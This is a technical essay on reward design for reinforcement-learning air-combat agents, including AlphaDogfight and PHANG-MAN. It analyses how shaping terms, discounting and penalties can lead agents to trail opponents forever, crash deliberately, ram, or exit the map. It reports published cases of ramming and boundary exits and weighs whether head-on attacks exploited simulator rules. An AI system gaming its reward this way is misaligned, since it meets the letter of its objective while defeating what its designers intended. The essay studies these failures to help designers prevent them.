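Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where two agents could take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate. Trying to coordinate gave a reward of 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, while a misleading one lowered it to zero, with the agents taking the safe 9. When the researchers replaced the misleading potential with ordinary bonuses, the agents settled on the outcome with a reward of −10, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

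This matters less in a one-on-one dogfight if the game is *zero-sum* (one side's gain is exactly the other's loss), because each side's expected payoff is then the same in every equilibrium. It could matter more for teams of aircraft, which have to coordinate. In either case, self-play may not find an equilibrium, even if the added rewards leave the equilibria unchanged.

Ordinary shaping can also stop a dogfight from being zero-sum. The relative-position term that Pope and colleagues used for their control-zone policy gives about +1 to an aircraft directly behind its opponent and −1 to the opponent. But it gives about −1 to both aircraft in a head-on pass and 0 to both when they fly directly apart. On that term alone, two copies of the policy would both earn more by flying away from each other than by meeting head-on, a shared incentive that the competition's rules don't contain.

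### A reward for tracking can be worth more than a kill

Suppose a designer adds a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays behind its opponent with its nose on it. A kill pays 50 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, tracking the opponent forever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

An agent that can kill at any moment earns 50 by doing so immediately. If it waits k steps first, it earns 100 − 50 × 0.99ᵏ, which is 75 after 69 steps. This return keeps rising towards 100 the longer the agent waits, so the best policy is never to shoot. A time limit helps only a little, because an agent that can observe the clock and is certain of its shot earns the most by trailing until the last step and shooting then.

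If tracking earns a reward of c per step, taking an available kill is better than trailing only if the kill's reward exceeds c/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example. A kill reward of 150 would therefore make taking the kill the better choice, although the tracking reward would still not be potential-based. The converse that Lu and colleagues proved means that such a reward can change the best tactic in some game, not that every bonus does so in every task.

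PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy had a reward similar to the one in this example. Its relative-position term gave about 1 point per step for a perfect position behind the opponent, and γ was 0.99, so holding that position forever was also worth about 100 points. The policy received nothing for the kill itself, but it earned 3 points for each step on target. Against an opponent with normal health at 1,500 ft, a kill takes about 84 steps at 4 points each, which is worth roughly 228 points after discounting. Shooting the opponent down was therefore worth more than trailing it with the nose slightly off target.

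The last hit is the exception because it earns 4 points but ends a stream of rewards worth 100. An agent would therefore earn the most by stopping one hit short of the kill and following the damaged aircraft. PHANG-MAN's policies could not time this deliberately because they did not observe the opponent's health. Adding health to the observations, which looks like an obvious improvement, could have let them do so.

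These are calculations from published rewards, and no case of an air combat agent trailing a beatable opponent indefinitely appears to have been documented. In some studies, trailing is the goal. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) describes the aim of air combat as getting behind the opponent and following it as much as possible. Its agent earns a reward of up to 1 per step for doing so at a distance of 10 to 100 m. An agent that never finishes the fight is doing what the designers asked, although the same reward would be faulty in a competition decided by kills.

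Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding a good position only when the agent makes a kill. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the kill reward depends on the angle between the aircraft and on how much ammunition remains. The agent cannot collect this reward by waiting. It may still pass up a poor shot for a better one later, but the designers intended that trade-off.

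### Discounting depends on the control rate

A discount factor, γ, applies at each step, so its effect over a given number of seconds depends on how often the agent acts. By a common rule of thumb, an agent's *horizon*, roughly how far ahead rewards still count for much, is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, or two seconds for an agent that acts 50 times per second. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

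| Policy | Decisions per second | γ | Horizon | Present value of 1,000 points in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANG-MAN, low-level policies | 50 | 0.99 | 2 s | 6.6 |
| PHANG-MAN, selector | 10 | 0.99 | 10 s | 366 |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | 100 | 0.995 | 2 s | 6.7 |

A two-second horizon is short for a dogfight, where a turn to get behind the opponent can take much longer. For an agent at 50 steps per second, a 1,000-point kill ten seconds away has the same present value as about seven steps, or a seventh of a second, of a tracking reward of 1 per step. Raising the kill reward makes the agent take a shot it already has, but does much less to make it give up a decent position now for a better one later. PHANG-MAN's selector had a horizon five times as long as the policies beneath it, which may have partly compensated for their short horizons, though the team did not test this.

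The same γ would give a longer horizon in a slower task. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020), in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, trained an air traffic controller that gives each aircraft an instruction every five seconds. With a γ of 0.99, such a controller would have a horizon of more than eight minutes.

A designer who changes the control rate also has to adjust the discount factor γ and any per-step rewards. Going from 10 to 50 decisions per second while keeping the same horizon in seconds means raising γ from 0.99 to about 0.998. A tracking reward of 1 per step would also have to fall to 0.2, or it would add up to five times as much per second. If the designer changes γ but not the tracking reward, the value of endless tracking rises from 100 to about 500, and a kill reward that was large enough before may now be too small.

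The control rate also affects potential-based shaping, though it doesn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward, because γ reduces the new potential before the old one is subtracted. With γ at 0.99, the reward is positive only if the potential grows by more than about 1% per step, or about 65% per second at 50 steps per second. An agent slowly working its way behind an opponent would receive a small penalty at nearly every step, even though the total over the episode is correct.

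This can harm early learning. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state to correct the signs of the added rewards. The agent then receives a large reward or penalty when the episode ends, which can lead an inexperienced agent to seek or avoid ending it. In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the true value of each square as its potential, which is the best guidance possible. It still failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps when its initial value estimates were badly chosen.

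### A 2026 reward that leaves out the discount factor

Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, train a drone to reach a target inside a 10 km square patrolled by five hostile drones. At each step, it receives

$$-\lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1})$$

where d is its distance from the target and λ is a weight. Fu and Yang call this reward potential-based. It does resemble a change in potential, with Φ = −λd, but the theorem's formula for that potential gives

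$$F = -\gamma\lambda d_t + \lambda d_{t-1} = -\lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1}) + \lambda(1-\gamma)\,d_t$$

The published reward is therefore F minus λ(1 − γ)d_t, which combines a true potential-based reward with a penalty at every step for being far from the target. The penalty disappears if γ is 1, but Fu and Yang used 0.99, and no other choice of potential removes it. Grześ makes the general point that a difference in potential without γ does not preserve the best policy.

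The effect is easiest to see when the drone waits by circling at a constant distance. The published reward is then zero, while discounting reduces the value of the approach still to come. A wait of 60 steps reduces that value by 45%. The exact form adds λ(1 − γ)d for each step of waiting, which offsets the loss precisely.

The missing factor has little effect when a mission is short compared with the horizon. But if the drone decides once per second, flying 10 km at its cruising speed of 25 m/s takes 400 steps, or four horizons. The penalty could then change a close decision between waiting for a patrol to leave and flying through its radar coverage. Fu and Yang describe one flight in which their drone detours and waits for two enemies to leave, so this choice can arise. How often the penalty changes the decision depends on the size of λ compared with the penalty for detection.

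The published formula also departs from the theorem at the end of the episode, where the potential should be zero. It uses the drone's actual distance instead, so a drone that fails 2 km from the target earns more from the shaping term than one that fails 8 km away.

The penalty for staying far away still partly matches what the designers want, because the mission is to reach the target as quickly as possible while avoiding the enemy. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) deliberately uses negative distance as a reward so that its aircraft closes quickly on the opponent. Fu and Yang's best agent succeeded in 88% of test runs, against 64% for a standard learner, but that comparison tested a change in learning method, not the shaping term. Their results are still valid, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not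 apply to their reward.

The shorter formula may be easier to learn from. Five kilometres from the target, with one-second steps and distance in metres, it gives a reward of 25λ for flying straight towards the target and −25λ for flying straight away. The exact form gives about 75λ and 25λ. The difference between the two directions is about the same, but under the exact form an agent that has only tried flying away would receive a positive reward for it.

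### APL and Lockheed Martin on shaping

APL and Lockheed Martin used the same simulator but disagreed about reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues, at APL, warned that it can lead to unintended behaviour and limits the search for optimal policies. Pope and colleagues, at Lockheed Martin, called it necessary because it let them build in pilots' knowledge, and because they thought other remedies for sparse rewards, such as learning from failed attempts, still required too much experience from a slow simulator.

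APL's warning about optimal policies is correct for ordinary shaping, but not for all shaping. A potential-based reward can include the same expert advice without changing the best policy. Poor advice can still slow an agent's learning or, as Devlin and Kudenko found, lead several learners to a worse equilibrium.

Lockheed Martin also used rewards to give its low-level policies different fighting styles, which potential-based shaping could not have done. If the rewards of the aggressive and conservative shooters had differed only by a potential-based term, both would have had the same best policy, and any difference in style would have come from incomplete training. The team needed rewards that changed the best tactic, and it accepted the risk that they would change it in unplanned ways. It limited that risk by keeping the selector's reward close to the official score. The selector's pointing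 term was a penalty, so the agent could not accumulate reward from it by prolonging the fight, although penalties can give an agent a reason to end an episode early.

Neither group published a direct comparison of shaped and unshaped agents. More recent designers mostly side with Lockheed Martin. Li and colleagues write that relying only on the final result often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable, although they cite an earlier team that trained missile combat policies with a reward based on kills. Under Li and colleagues' reward, if γ were 0.99, endless pointing would be worth at most 40. An immediate win, worth 300, would easily beat that, but a win more than about 200 steps away would be discounted to less than 40.

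*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, by Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), comes closest to testing the dispute. They share both sides' concerns that a sparse reward slows learning and that a hand-made one can pull the agent away from the original task. Their method starts with the hand-made reward and moves gradually to the sparse one, so no shaping remains by the end of training. The resulting agent won more than 98.3% of its fights against an aircraft in level flight, and an average of 67.4% against agents trained on only one of the two rewards.

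This supports Lockheed Martin's view that shaping helps an agent get started and APL's view that it can hold the finished agent back. But the task was easier than AlphaDogfight's. The simulator treated each aircraft as a point with its throttle fixed at maximum. The agent only had to reach a favourable position, within 60° on both angles, and did not have to keep a gun aimed at the target.

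## Crashing, ramming and leaving the fight

Once an episode ends, the agent receives no more rewards or penalties. An agent that expects to lose points at every step can therefore score higher by ending the episode early, unlike one that expects to gain points from the rest of the fight. Depending on the simulator, it can end the episode by hitting the ground, colliding with the opponent or flying out of the permitted area.

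### When diving into the ground pays

PHANG-MAN's relative-position term subtracted 1 point for every step an opponent stayed on the agent's tail. With γ at 0.99, an agent that cannot escape expects a return of −100, compared with +100 for tracking an opponent indefinitely.

If a crash costs 50 points and ends the episode, diving into the ground is the better choice by up to 50 points. More generally, when the chase costs c per step and a crash costs P, the dive pays whenever

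$$P < \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The time it takes to reach the ground doesn't affect this condition, but it does affect how much the agent gains by diving. A dive that takes k steps returns −100 + 50 × 0.99ᵏ. At 50 steps per second, the agent gains about 30 points if the ground is one second away, 4 points if it is five seconds away and 0.3 if it is ten. An agent would therefore learn this behavior most easily in fights close to the ground.

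If being shot down also loses the agent 50 points, the risk of gunfire doesn't discourage diving, because a dive spares the agent the penalties it would collect before being shot down. In this example, diving stops being the better choice once the agent's chance of shaking off its pursuer exceeds about 1% per step, or 40% per second. A trained agent might manage that, but an untrained one can't yet evade, so its expected return if it flies on is close to −100. If it learns to dive before it learns to evade, it gets less practice at evading.

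Under PHANG-MAN's published reward, whether an agent loses fewer points by crashing than by staying in the fight depends on whether the opponent is shooting. The deck term subtracts up to 4 points per step, starting at about 1,300 ft, and Pope and colleagues list no separate penalty for losing the aircraft. An aircraft descending at 500 ft per second crosses the last 300 ft in 30 steps and loses a little over 100 points after discounting. The conservative shooter also loses 1 point per step when the opponent is directly behind it, so it loses about 130 points in all by diving, compared with 100 by staying.

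If the opponent also hits the shooter at every step, the shooter loses 4 points per step. It then loses about 210 points by diving and about 400 by staying, because the tenfold health used in training lets the shooting go on for many seconds. With normal health, an opponent at 1,500 ft would end the fight in 1.7 seconds. The shooter would lose about 226 points by staying, so diving would save very little. The inflated health may therefore have created an incentive to crash, although a turn that spoils the opponent's aim would usually lose fewer points than diving or staying.

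### Repairs that work and repairs that move the problem

| Change to the first example | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the crash penalty from 50 to 150 | The dive stops paying, but pays again if γ rises to 0.998, where the chase costs 500 |
| Add a time limit | The dive pays only while more than 69 steps (1.4 seconds) remain |
| Add 1 point per step for staying alive | The dive stops paying, but the agent now gains by prolonging any fight in which nobody is chasing it |
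| Add an automatic override that keeps the aircraft off the ground | The agent can't dive, but still gains from any other way of ending the episode |
| Set the crash penalty above c/(1 − γ), and recalculate it whenever c or γ changes | The dive never pays |
| Make the position term potential-based | The shaping no longer gives a reason to dive |

The formula in the fifth row works only if c is the largest total penalty the agent can receive in one step, not the penalty from any single term. Designers who choose terms separately can easily miss this.

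*ACE*, Greco's master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, makes the penalty for crashing much larger than the penalty for being shot down. An agent that leaves the altitude band between 1,000 and 10,000 m loses 5,000 points, while one that the opponent destroys loses 250. An aircraft under steady fire loses about 10 points per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total discounted loss from endless fire would be only about 1,000 points, but with γ at 0.998 it would equal the crash penalty.

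Greco also reduces the combat terms below 2,000 m, down to 5% of their normal size at 1,000 m, so that an agent gains less from fighting low. But this also reduces the penalty of 4 points per step for being in the opponent's gun zone. At 1,800 m, that penalty is about 0.8 points per step smaller, while the penalty for flying low is 0.4, so on those two terms an aircraft in the gun zone scores slightly better than at 2,000 m. Below about 1,600 m, the low-altitude penalty is larger than the reduction. The effect is small and is inferred from the formulas, not from observed flights.

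The sign of the per-step reward determines whether an agent gains by prolonging an episode or by ending it early. In one of Greco's simpler tasks, following a moving point, the reward includes a negative constant that keeps it from ever being positive, so the agent can't collect points by loitering. But an always-negative reward gives a failing agent a reason to end the episode. In a task with realistic flight dynamics, an agent flying an aircraft to a fixed point loses 1 point per step for every 100 m of altitude error and 500 points for a crash. If γ is 0.99, an agent that can't correct an error of more than 500 m does better by crashing. For randomly placed points, Greco uses a mostly positive reward, so an agent that crashes usually loses future reward as well as incurring a penalty.

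### Ramming as an exchange

A collision destroys both aircraft, so its value depends on what the agent gains for a kill, K, and what it loses with its own aircraft, L. If the simulator counts a ram as a kill, the agent receives K − L. Suppose that by fighting on normally it would lose its aircraft with probability p and make a kill with probability q, but not both. It would then expect qK − pL. Leaving aside discounting and per-step rewards, ramming is better when

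$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

An agent in no danger and with no prospect of a kill (p and q both zero) gains from ramming only if a kill is worth more than its own aircraft. If it has a 50% chance of losing its aircraft anyway, this threshold falls to half the aircraft's value, and at 90% it falls to a tenth. A better chance of winning raises the threshold, and in an even fight, where p equals q, a kill must again be worth more than the aircraft.

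| Reward | Kill | Own loss | Ratio | Risk of loss above which a mutual kill pays, with no other chance of a kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, attack policy, kill from behind | 10 | 5 | 2 | Pays at any risk, even zero |
| Light Aircraft Game | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0% |
| Greco, separate rewards for each side | 250 | 250 | 1 | 0% |
| *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics*, fight policy, lowest kill reward | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |

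These figures show what the rewards encourage, not how agents actually behave. They apply to ramming only if the simulator counts a collision as a kill. Otherwise, they apply to two aircraft shooting each other down.

The incentive remains when the game is zero-sum. Greco's zero-sum version gives both agents 0 if they destroy each other at the same moment. That is worse than winning but better than losing, so zero-sum scoring makes a mutual kill attractive to whichever side is behind. An agent also receives 5,000 points if only its opponent leaves the altitude band, which gives it a large incentive to lure the opponent into the ground.

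If the designer gives no reward for a kill by ramming, K is zero for that manoeuvre. Ramming then brings only the penalty L, which is never better than a fight the agent might survive, unless the agent loses points at every step of the fight. In that case, ramming becomes another way to end the episode, and the designer needs a penalty for the agent's own loss that meets the same condition as the crash penalty.

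### Agents that rammed or left the area

First-hand accounts of such behaviour are hard to find. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest one, about ramming, in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, another version of the pursuit-lock-launch study. Their agent has one missile, and to get a lock it must keep its target within 15° of its flight path, at a range of 100 to 3,000 m, for five seconds. They report that the trained agent "mastered" two ways of bringing the opponent down: hitting it with the missile and flying straight into it.

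The reward gave 800 points for a missile hit and nothing for a ram. Its other four terms penalised distance from the target, pointing away from it, flying too high or too low, and launching a missile. An episode ended when the opponent went down, so ramming stopped these penalties, and no term penalised the agent for losing its own aircraft. The distance and pointing penalties also shrank to zero as the agent flew directly at its target, so a collision could equally have resulted from pursuing the target without ever launching.

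Li, Zuo and colleagues don't say how often the agent rammed, against which opponents or at what stage of training. They also don't say whether they withheld the reward for ramming before or after they saw the agent do it. They note that firing a missile earned more reward and was the behaviour they wanted. Their success rates count only missile kills, so the rates don't distinguish failures in which the agent lost its opponent from those in which it collided with it. The opponents flew straight, weaved or circled, so the agent was not ramming to avoid defeat.

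*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a two-dimensional study by Selmonaj's group, gives the clearest account of agents leaving the area. Its escape policy loses 2 points if an opponent destroys its aircraft, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for hitting the edge of the map. The researchers compared this policy, which has no per-step reward, with two versions that added one. The first gave 0.1 points per step for staying more than 13 km from opponents and subtracted 0.1 for being within 6 km. The second also required a speed above 600 knots for the bonus and below 300 knots for the penalty.

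Both additions slightly shortened the agents' survival in training. In testing, the agents lost more often, especially with the speed bonus, and playbacks showed the faster agents leaving the area more often. The researchers' explanation is that an agent could collect enough bonuses to finish with a positive total even after its aircraft was destroyed.

That explanation is incomplete, because an agent that loses its aircraft also loses its remaining bonuses. With the study's γ of 0.95, an endless bonus of 0.1 per step has a discounted value of 2 points, so leaving the map, which carries a 5-point penalty, was never a good way to increase the total reward. The exits look more like a side effect of speed and distance. On a map 30 km across, staying 13 km from opponents pushes an aircraft towards the edges. At 600 knots, the more agile of the two aircraft types has a turning radius of about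 3.5 km, so it must start turning well before the boundary. The bonus rewarded flying that made accidents likely, which is a fault in the reward even if the agent gained nothing from leaving the map.

The version without per-step rewards did best, as would be expected from how rewards affect early termination. An agent that faces only a penalty at the end has a reason to postpone it, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller.

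Zhu and colleagues may have observed deliberate crashing when they compared shaped and sparse rewards. Their hand-made shaping term was always negative, and subtracted at least a fixed extra amount per step once the opponent came within 3 km. An agent trained with this term throughout won every test fight from an advantageous start, which shows that it could fly. From a disadvantageous start it won none, and its fights lasted 26 seconds on average. Agents trained on the sparse reward won 7% of fights from the same disadvantageous start, and those fights averaged 45 seconds.

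The shaped agent therefore never failed by running out of time. Each failed fight must have ended with the agent either in its opponent's firing envelope or outside its own limits on altitude, speed or load. The second ending is more plausible because the opponent only flew straight and level. The agent may have learned to stop the penalties by breaking a limit, but it may also never have learned to recover from a bad start. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the bias from shaping. They do not call the failures deliberate or report how the fights ended.

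### Hitting the ground in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Many of the early AlphaDogfight crashes were simple mistakes. After the 2020 final, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that the competing programs had at first repeatedly made such errors and flown into the ground. One of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day, but the report gives no reason for those crashes. A crash is evidence of an exploit only if the agent can fly safely in similar conditions and crashes mainly when it has something to gain, and nothing in the report suggests this.

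According to the same report, the winner, Heron Systems' agent, sometimes passed within 100 ft of its opponent after a head-on gun attack. US pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 ft apart. These passes were near misses rather than rams. The simulated gun did no damage inside 500 ft, so the agent gained nothing from it at that distance. A policy that held its aim for as long as possible before turning away would pass this close.

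In PHANG-MAN's evaluation, Pope and colleagues counted how many of each version's wins and losses over 300 games came from gunfire and how many came from one aircraft breaking the hard deck.

| Version | Wins | Opponent broke the deck | Losses | Agent broke the deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 8 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 158 | 2 | 102 | 7 |
| 9b (submitted) | 191 | 8 | 57 | 0 |
| 10 | 150 | 6 | 59 | 3 |
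| 11a | 179 | 14 | 60 | 0 |
| 11b | 184 | 6 | 58 | 3 |
| All thirteen | 2,189 | 86 | 984 | 30 |

Breaking the deck decided 116 of 3,900 games, or 3%, and the submitted version never lost that way. The team trained two of the three opponents, the aggressive and conservative shooters, with inflated health, so these totals also give a rough check on the incentive to dive under fire. Those two opponents broke the deck in 51 of their 2,600 games and lost 1,402 to gunfire. If they had learned to dive whenever they were held under fire, they would have lost far more games by breaking the deck. The check is limited because diving would help only close to the ground, and the published results don't record how many fights went there.

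An aircraft that broke the deck lost regardless of the cause, so a pilot or program could win by drawing its opponent into a descent it couldn't pull out of. Pope and colleagues mention that facing an opponent that forced many deck hits showed them their agent needed a low-level policy with better low-altitude tactics. Forcing an enemy into the ground also works in real combat, so the rule isn't faulty for rewarding it. The 86 wins by deck could include descents forced this way as well as the opponent's own mistakes.

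Each low-level policy already avoided the deck, but the team added a deck penalty to the selector's reward so that it wouldn't learn to switch between policies in ways that could take the aircraft too low. Version 10, whose selector had no such penalty, lost 3 games by flying below the deck. Version 11b, which had the penalty, also lost 3, and version 11a lost none. These numbers are too small to show whether the penalty helped. The low-level policies' training may have been enough without it.

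### What the penalties suggest

Designers publish their final rewards but seldom their failed agents. A penalty for some behaviour shows that the designers at least considered it, but is weak evidence that an agent ever behaved that way, because a careful designer might add the same penalty in advance.

In the two-dimensional study by Selmonaj's group, the fight policy earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill and loses 5 for hitting the boundary. The researchers give an unusually explicit reason for choosing 5, which is that an agent that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary should finish with a negative total. They add that boundary hits may be rarer than other events and so need a larger penalty to influence learning. These reasons suggest they were more concerned about careless flying after a success than about deliberate exits.

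The boundary penalty gives an agent a reason to stay inside the map because it is larger than the penalty for being shot down, which is 2 and is the worst an opponent can inflict. It doesn't need to cancel the reward for two kills, since the agent keeps the points it has already earned whether it leaves or stays. The commander's penalties are smaller but also make leaving worse than being shot down, with 2 for hitting the boundary and 1 for losing an aircraft, although two kills followed by a boundary hit add up to exactly zero.

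The collision penalty in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* is much weaker. The agent receives −1 for a crash, defined as two aircraft coming within 10 m of each other, and the same −1 for each step with an opponent directly behind it and pointing straight at it. If a collision ends the episode, an agent with an opponent on its tail could therefore crash, receive −1 once and avoid the penalties for later steps. If the episode continues, the penalty only discourages the agent from following too closely, which it might otherwise do because its reward for pursuit is the same at 10 m as at 100 m. Both aircraft are confined to a closed box, so the study needs no penalty for leaving.

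Zhu and colleagues give separate rewards for an "absolute" win, in which the agent reaches a firing position, and a "relative" win, in which the opponent breaks its own flight limits. They don't publish the values, but the names suggest that the reward for a relative win is smaller. That would make sense if opponents often defeated themselves early in training, since an agent given the full reward for those wins could learn to keep its distance and wait. An agent that breaks its own limits receives the same penalty as one that is shot down. It can therefore still get a higher total reward by breaking a limit whenever the per-step penalties for flying on would add up to more than the single penalty at the end.

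*Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* (2022), a study of small drones that intercept one another, ends the episode and subtracts 100 points if a drone leaves the area or rotates faster than 20 radians per second, about three full turns per second and far outside normal flight. The researchers may have added the rotation limit as a precaution or after seeing a policy spin its drone. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 is just enough to deter an agent that loses 1 point per step from ending the episode early, and too small to deter one that loses more.

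## How the rule for a kill shapes tactics

An agent that stays in the fight can still win in a way its designers did not expect, by adapting its tactics to the simulator's definition of a hit. In the best-known example, Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight finals in August 2020 with an agent that flew straight at its opponents and shot them from the front, an attack that US training rules forbid.

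### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron's agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success mainly to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. It then won all five fights against an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who had graduated from the service's Weapons Instructor Course. The Center for Public Integrity put the agent's record against other programs at 213 kills and 16 losses.

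Most of the fights were short. The agent turned towards its opponent at once, flew at it with its gun aimed and veered away at the last moment. Many opponents did not survive the first *merge*, when two aircraft meet and pass each other. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counts 15 valid gun attacks by the agent over the five fights and none by Banger.

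Banger said during the broadcast that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. According to Fortune (2020), he tried to dodge as the agent came at him, but it twisted around behind him more easily than a human pilot could. The Next Web quotes him as saying he lost most of his health in the initial turn. In the fifth fight, he turned out of the agent's plane of motion at up to 9 g and survived the early merges before losing.

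Lockheed Martin's agent had also attacked from the front in its win over Banger. Because the two companies trained their agents separately, the similarity suggests that the rules favoured this kind of attack.

### What the gun cone rewards

The AlphaDogfight gun damages whatever is inside its cone without firing bullets, so the agent only has to point at where its opponent is now. Real shells scatter, and the Navy commander explains that a real pilot also has to work out the target's plane of motion, its range and the *lead*, the distance to aim ahead of a moving target.

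The cone's radius grows from about 9 ft at a range of 500 ft to 52 ft at 3,000 ft, while an F-16's wingtips are about 16.5 ft from its centre. At 3,000 ft, the agent's nose can therefore point 36 ft beyond a wingtip and still be on target, although damage at that range is close to zero. The cone is as wide as the wingspan at about 945 ft but only about half as wide at 500 ft, where a shot that would hit the outer wing doesn't count if the simulator measures to the aircraft's centre. Because the rule is strictest at short range, where the damage is greatest, it favours an agent that can aim very precisely while closing fast.

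A head-on opponent is also a convenient target. It hardly moves across the agent's view until the last moment, and if it is attacking too, it flies into the cone by itself. If the two aircraft close at a constant v feet per second and the agent never loses its aim, the total damage over the pass is

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\cdot\frac{1}{v}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

| Closing speed | Time in the cone | Damage if the agent aims until 500 ft | Damage if it breaks off at 800 ft |
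|---|---|---|---|
| 833 ft/s | 3.0 s | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| 1,250 ft/s | 2.0 s | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1,500 ft/s | 1.7 s | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 ft/s | 1.25 s | 0.63 | 0.48 |

If full health is 1, a perfect pass kills at any closing speed up to 1,250 ft/s, or two aircraft flying at about 370 knots each. The true figures may be higher, because before Pope and colleagues raised the aircraft's health, they saw some training fights end one step after the first hit. The Navy commander estimates that a real head-on merge would leave about three seconds for a gun attack, which corresponds to the top row.

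The last column shows how much damage Lockheed Martin's agent gave up in the final by breaking off inside 800 ft. The stretch from 800 to 500 ft makes up 12% of the cone's length but accounts for 23% of the damage. At closing speeds between about 970 and 1,250 ft/s, an agent that holds its aim to 500 ft kills its opponent in one pass, while one that breaks off at 800 ft doesn't.

Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually died in the first nose-to-nose exchange, leaving Heron's agent with little health. When their agent survived that exchange, it could generally gain and keep a better position. The 16–4 score therefore probably overstates the gap between the two agents. Both did nearly enough damage to win in one pass, and a small but consistent advantage in aim decided most of the fights. Ben Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, says in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY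 AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that both agents were pointing at each other and doing damage, and that Heron's won many fights when the other's nose drifted off by one degree.

### Why pilots do not train for this attack

US training rules prohibit gun attacks from the front because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide. The Navy commander adds that most pilots therefore are not used to attacking this way and would be unlikely to hit if they tried.

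At a closing speed of 1,250 ft/s, two aircraft 500 ft apart on a collision course will meet in 0.4 seconds. Even an immediate 9 g turn moves an aircraft only about 23 ft sideways in that time, less than its wingspan. To keep the usual training separation of 500 ft from an opponent that flies straight on, the pilot would have to start turning at about 2,300 ft. By then, the AlphaDogfight gun would have done only 7% of the damage it could do in a full pass. A head-on attack is therefore almost useless to a pilot who keeps that separation, even with a gun that never misses.

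The published AlphaDogfight rules list no penalty for a collision, and even if the simulator counted collisions, an agent would have lost only the fight. Debris was not a danger either, because the simulated fight ended with the kill. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a real pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and draw metal into the engine.

Training rules shape human tactics too. Banger flew nearly standard F-16 manoeuvres, which pilots practise under a rule that prohibits frontal gun attacks. According to the Navy commander, instructors often let a practice fight continue after the first shots so that pilots learn more from it. Pilots then come to the debriefing pleased with their gun footage and learn that the opponent had shot them much earlier. Part of Heron's advantage may have come from fighting a pilot whose habits suited different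 rules.

### An exploit or a sound tactic?

DARPA treated the 5–0 win as a success, and its *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits the win to aggressive and precise manoeuvres that the pilot could not match. But Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told reporters that the agent behaved peculiarly at times and might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He did not identify an artifact, so his remark is only a hypothesis about the simulator.

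The Navy commander thought pilots should not dwell on the contest's artificial rules. He was impressed that the agent could refine its aim within seconds while avoiding a collision, without wasting energy or tiring in high-g turns. He expected the same speed to help with missiles, where a pilot also has to track a target, assess the shot and fire. But he thought some artificial features did matter, stressing that the agent always had perfect information and had no rules of engagement to follow. He thought real sensors were still some way from supplying the data it would need.

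The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose agent came sixth, had interviewed fighter pilots, who said the way to win was to get behind the opponent and stay there. Heron's agent won by facing its opponents instead, which GTRI (2020) describes as difficult and unusual for pilots. Eric Squires, who helped lead the institute's team, took this as a sign of how much the agent had learned on its own. He also said that a gap remained between the simulation and live flight.

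A tactic that an agent learns unaided isn't necessarily realistic, since agents find exploits in the same way. DeMay and colleagues conclude that the top teams could beat expert pilots, though with "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Perfect state information matters particularly in a head-on attack, where an agent has to keep its nose within 1° of the target while the range shrinks by more than 1,000 ft each second. A small error in the target's measured position could spoil its aim.

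The tactic also depends on how much an aircraft is worth. Bell said that Heron's agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, so it would accept a merge with a 51% chance of a kill. If a kill is worth K, losing the aircraft costs L and exactly one side dies, the attack pays when the chance of winning is above

$$\frac{L}{K+L}$$

If a kill and a loss count equally, the threshold is 50%. If losing an aircraft counts nine times as much as a kill, it rises to 90%. Heron's 80% success rate against Lockheed Martin would then be too low, while its 93% against all the other programs would be just high enough. Bell said Heron could make the agent protect itself more, but that a tactic that scares pilots may still be effective. Giving losses little weight may be reasonable for an unmanned aircraft. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, told the Center for Public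 Integrity that AI pilots could be sacrificed to draw fire away from human pilots.

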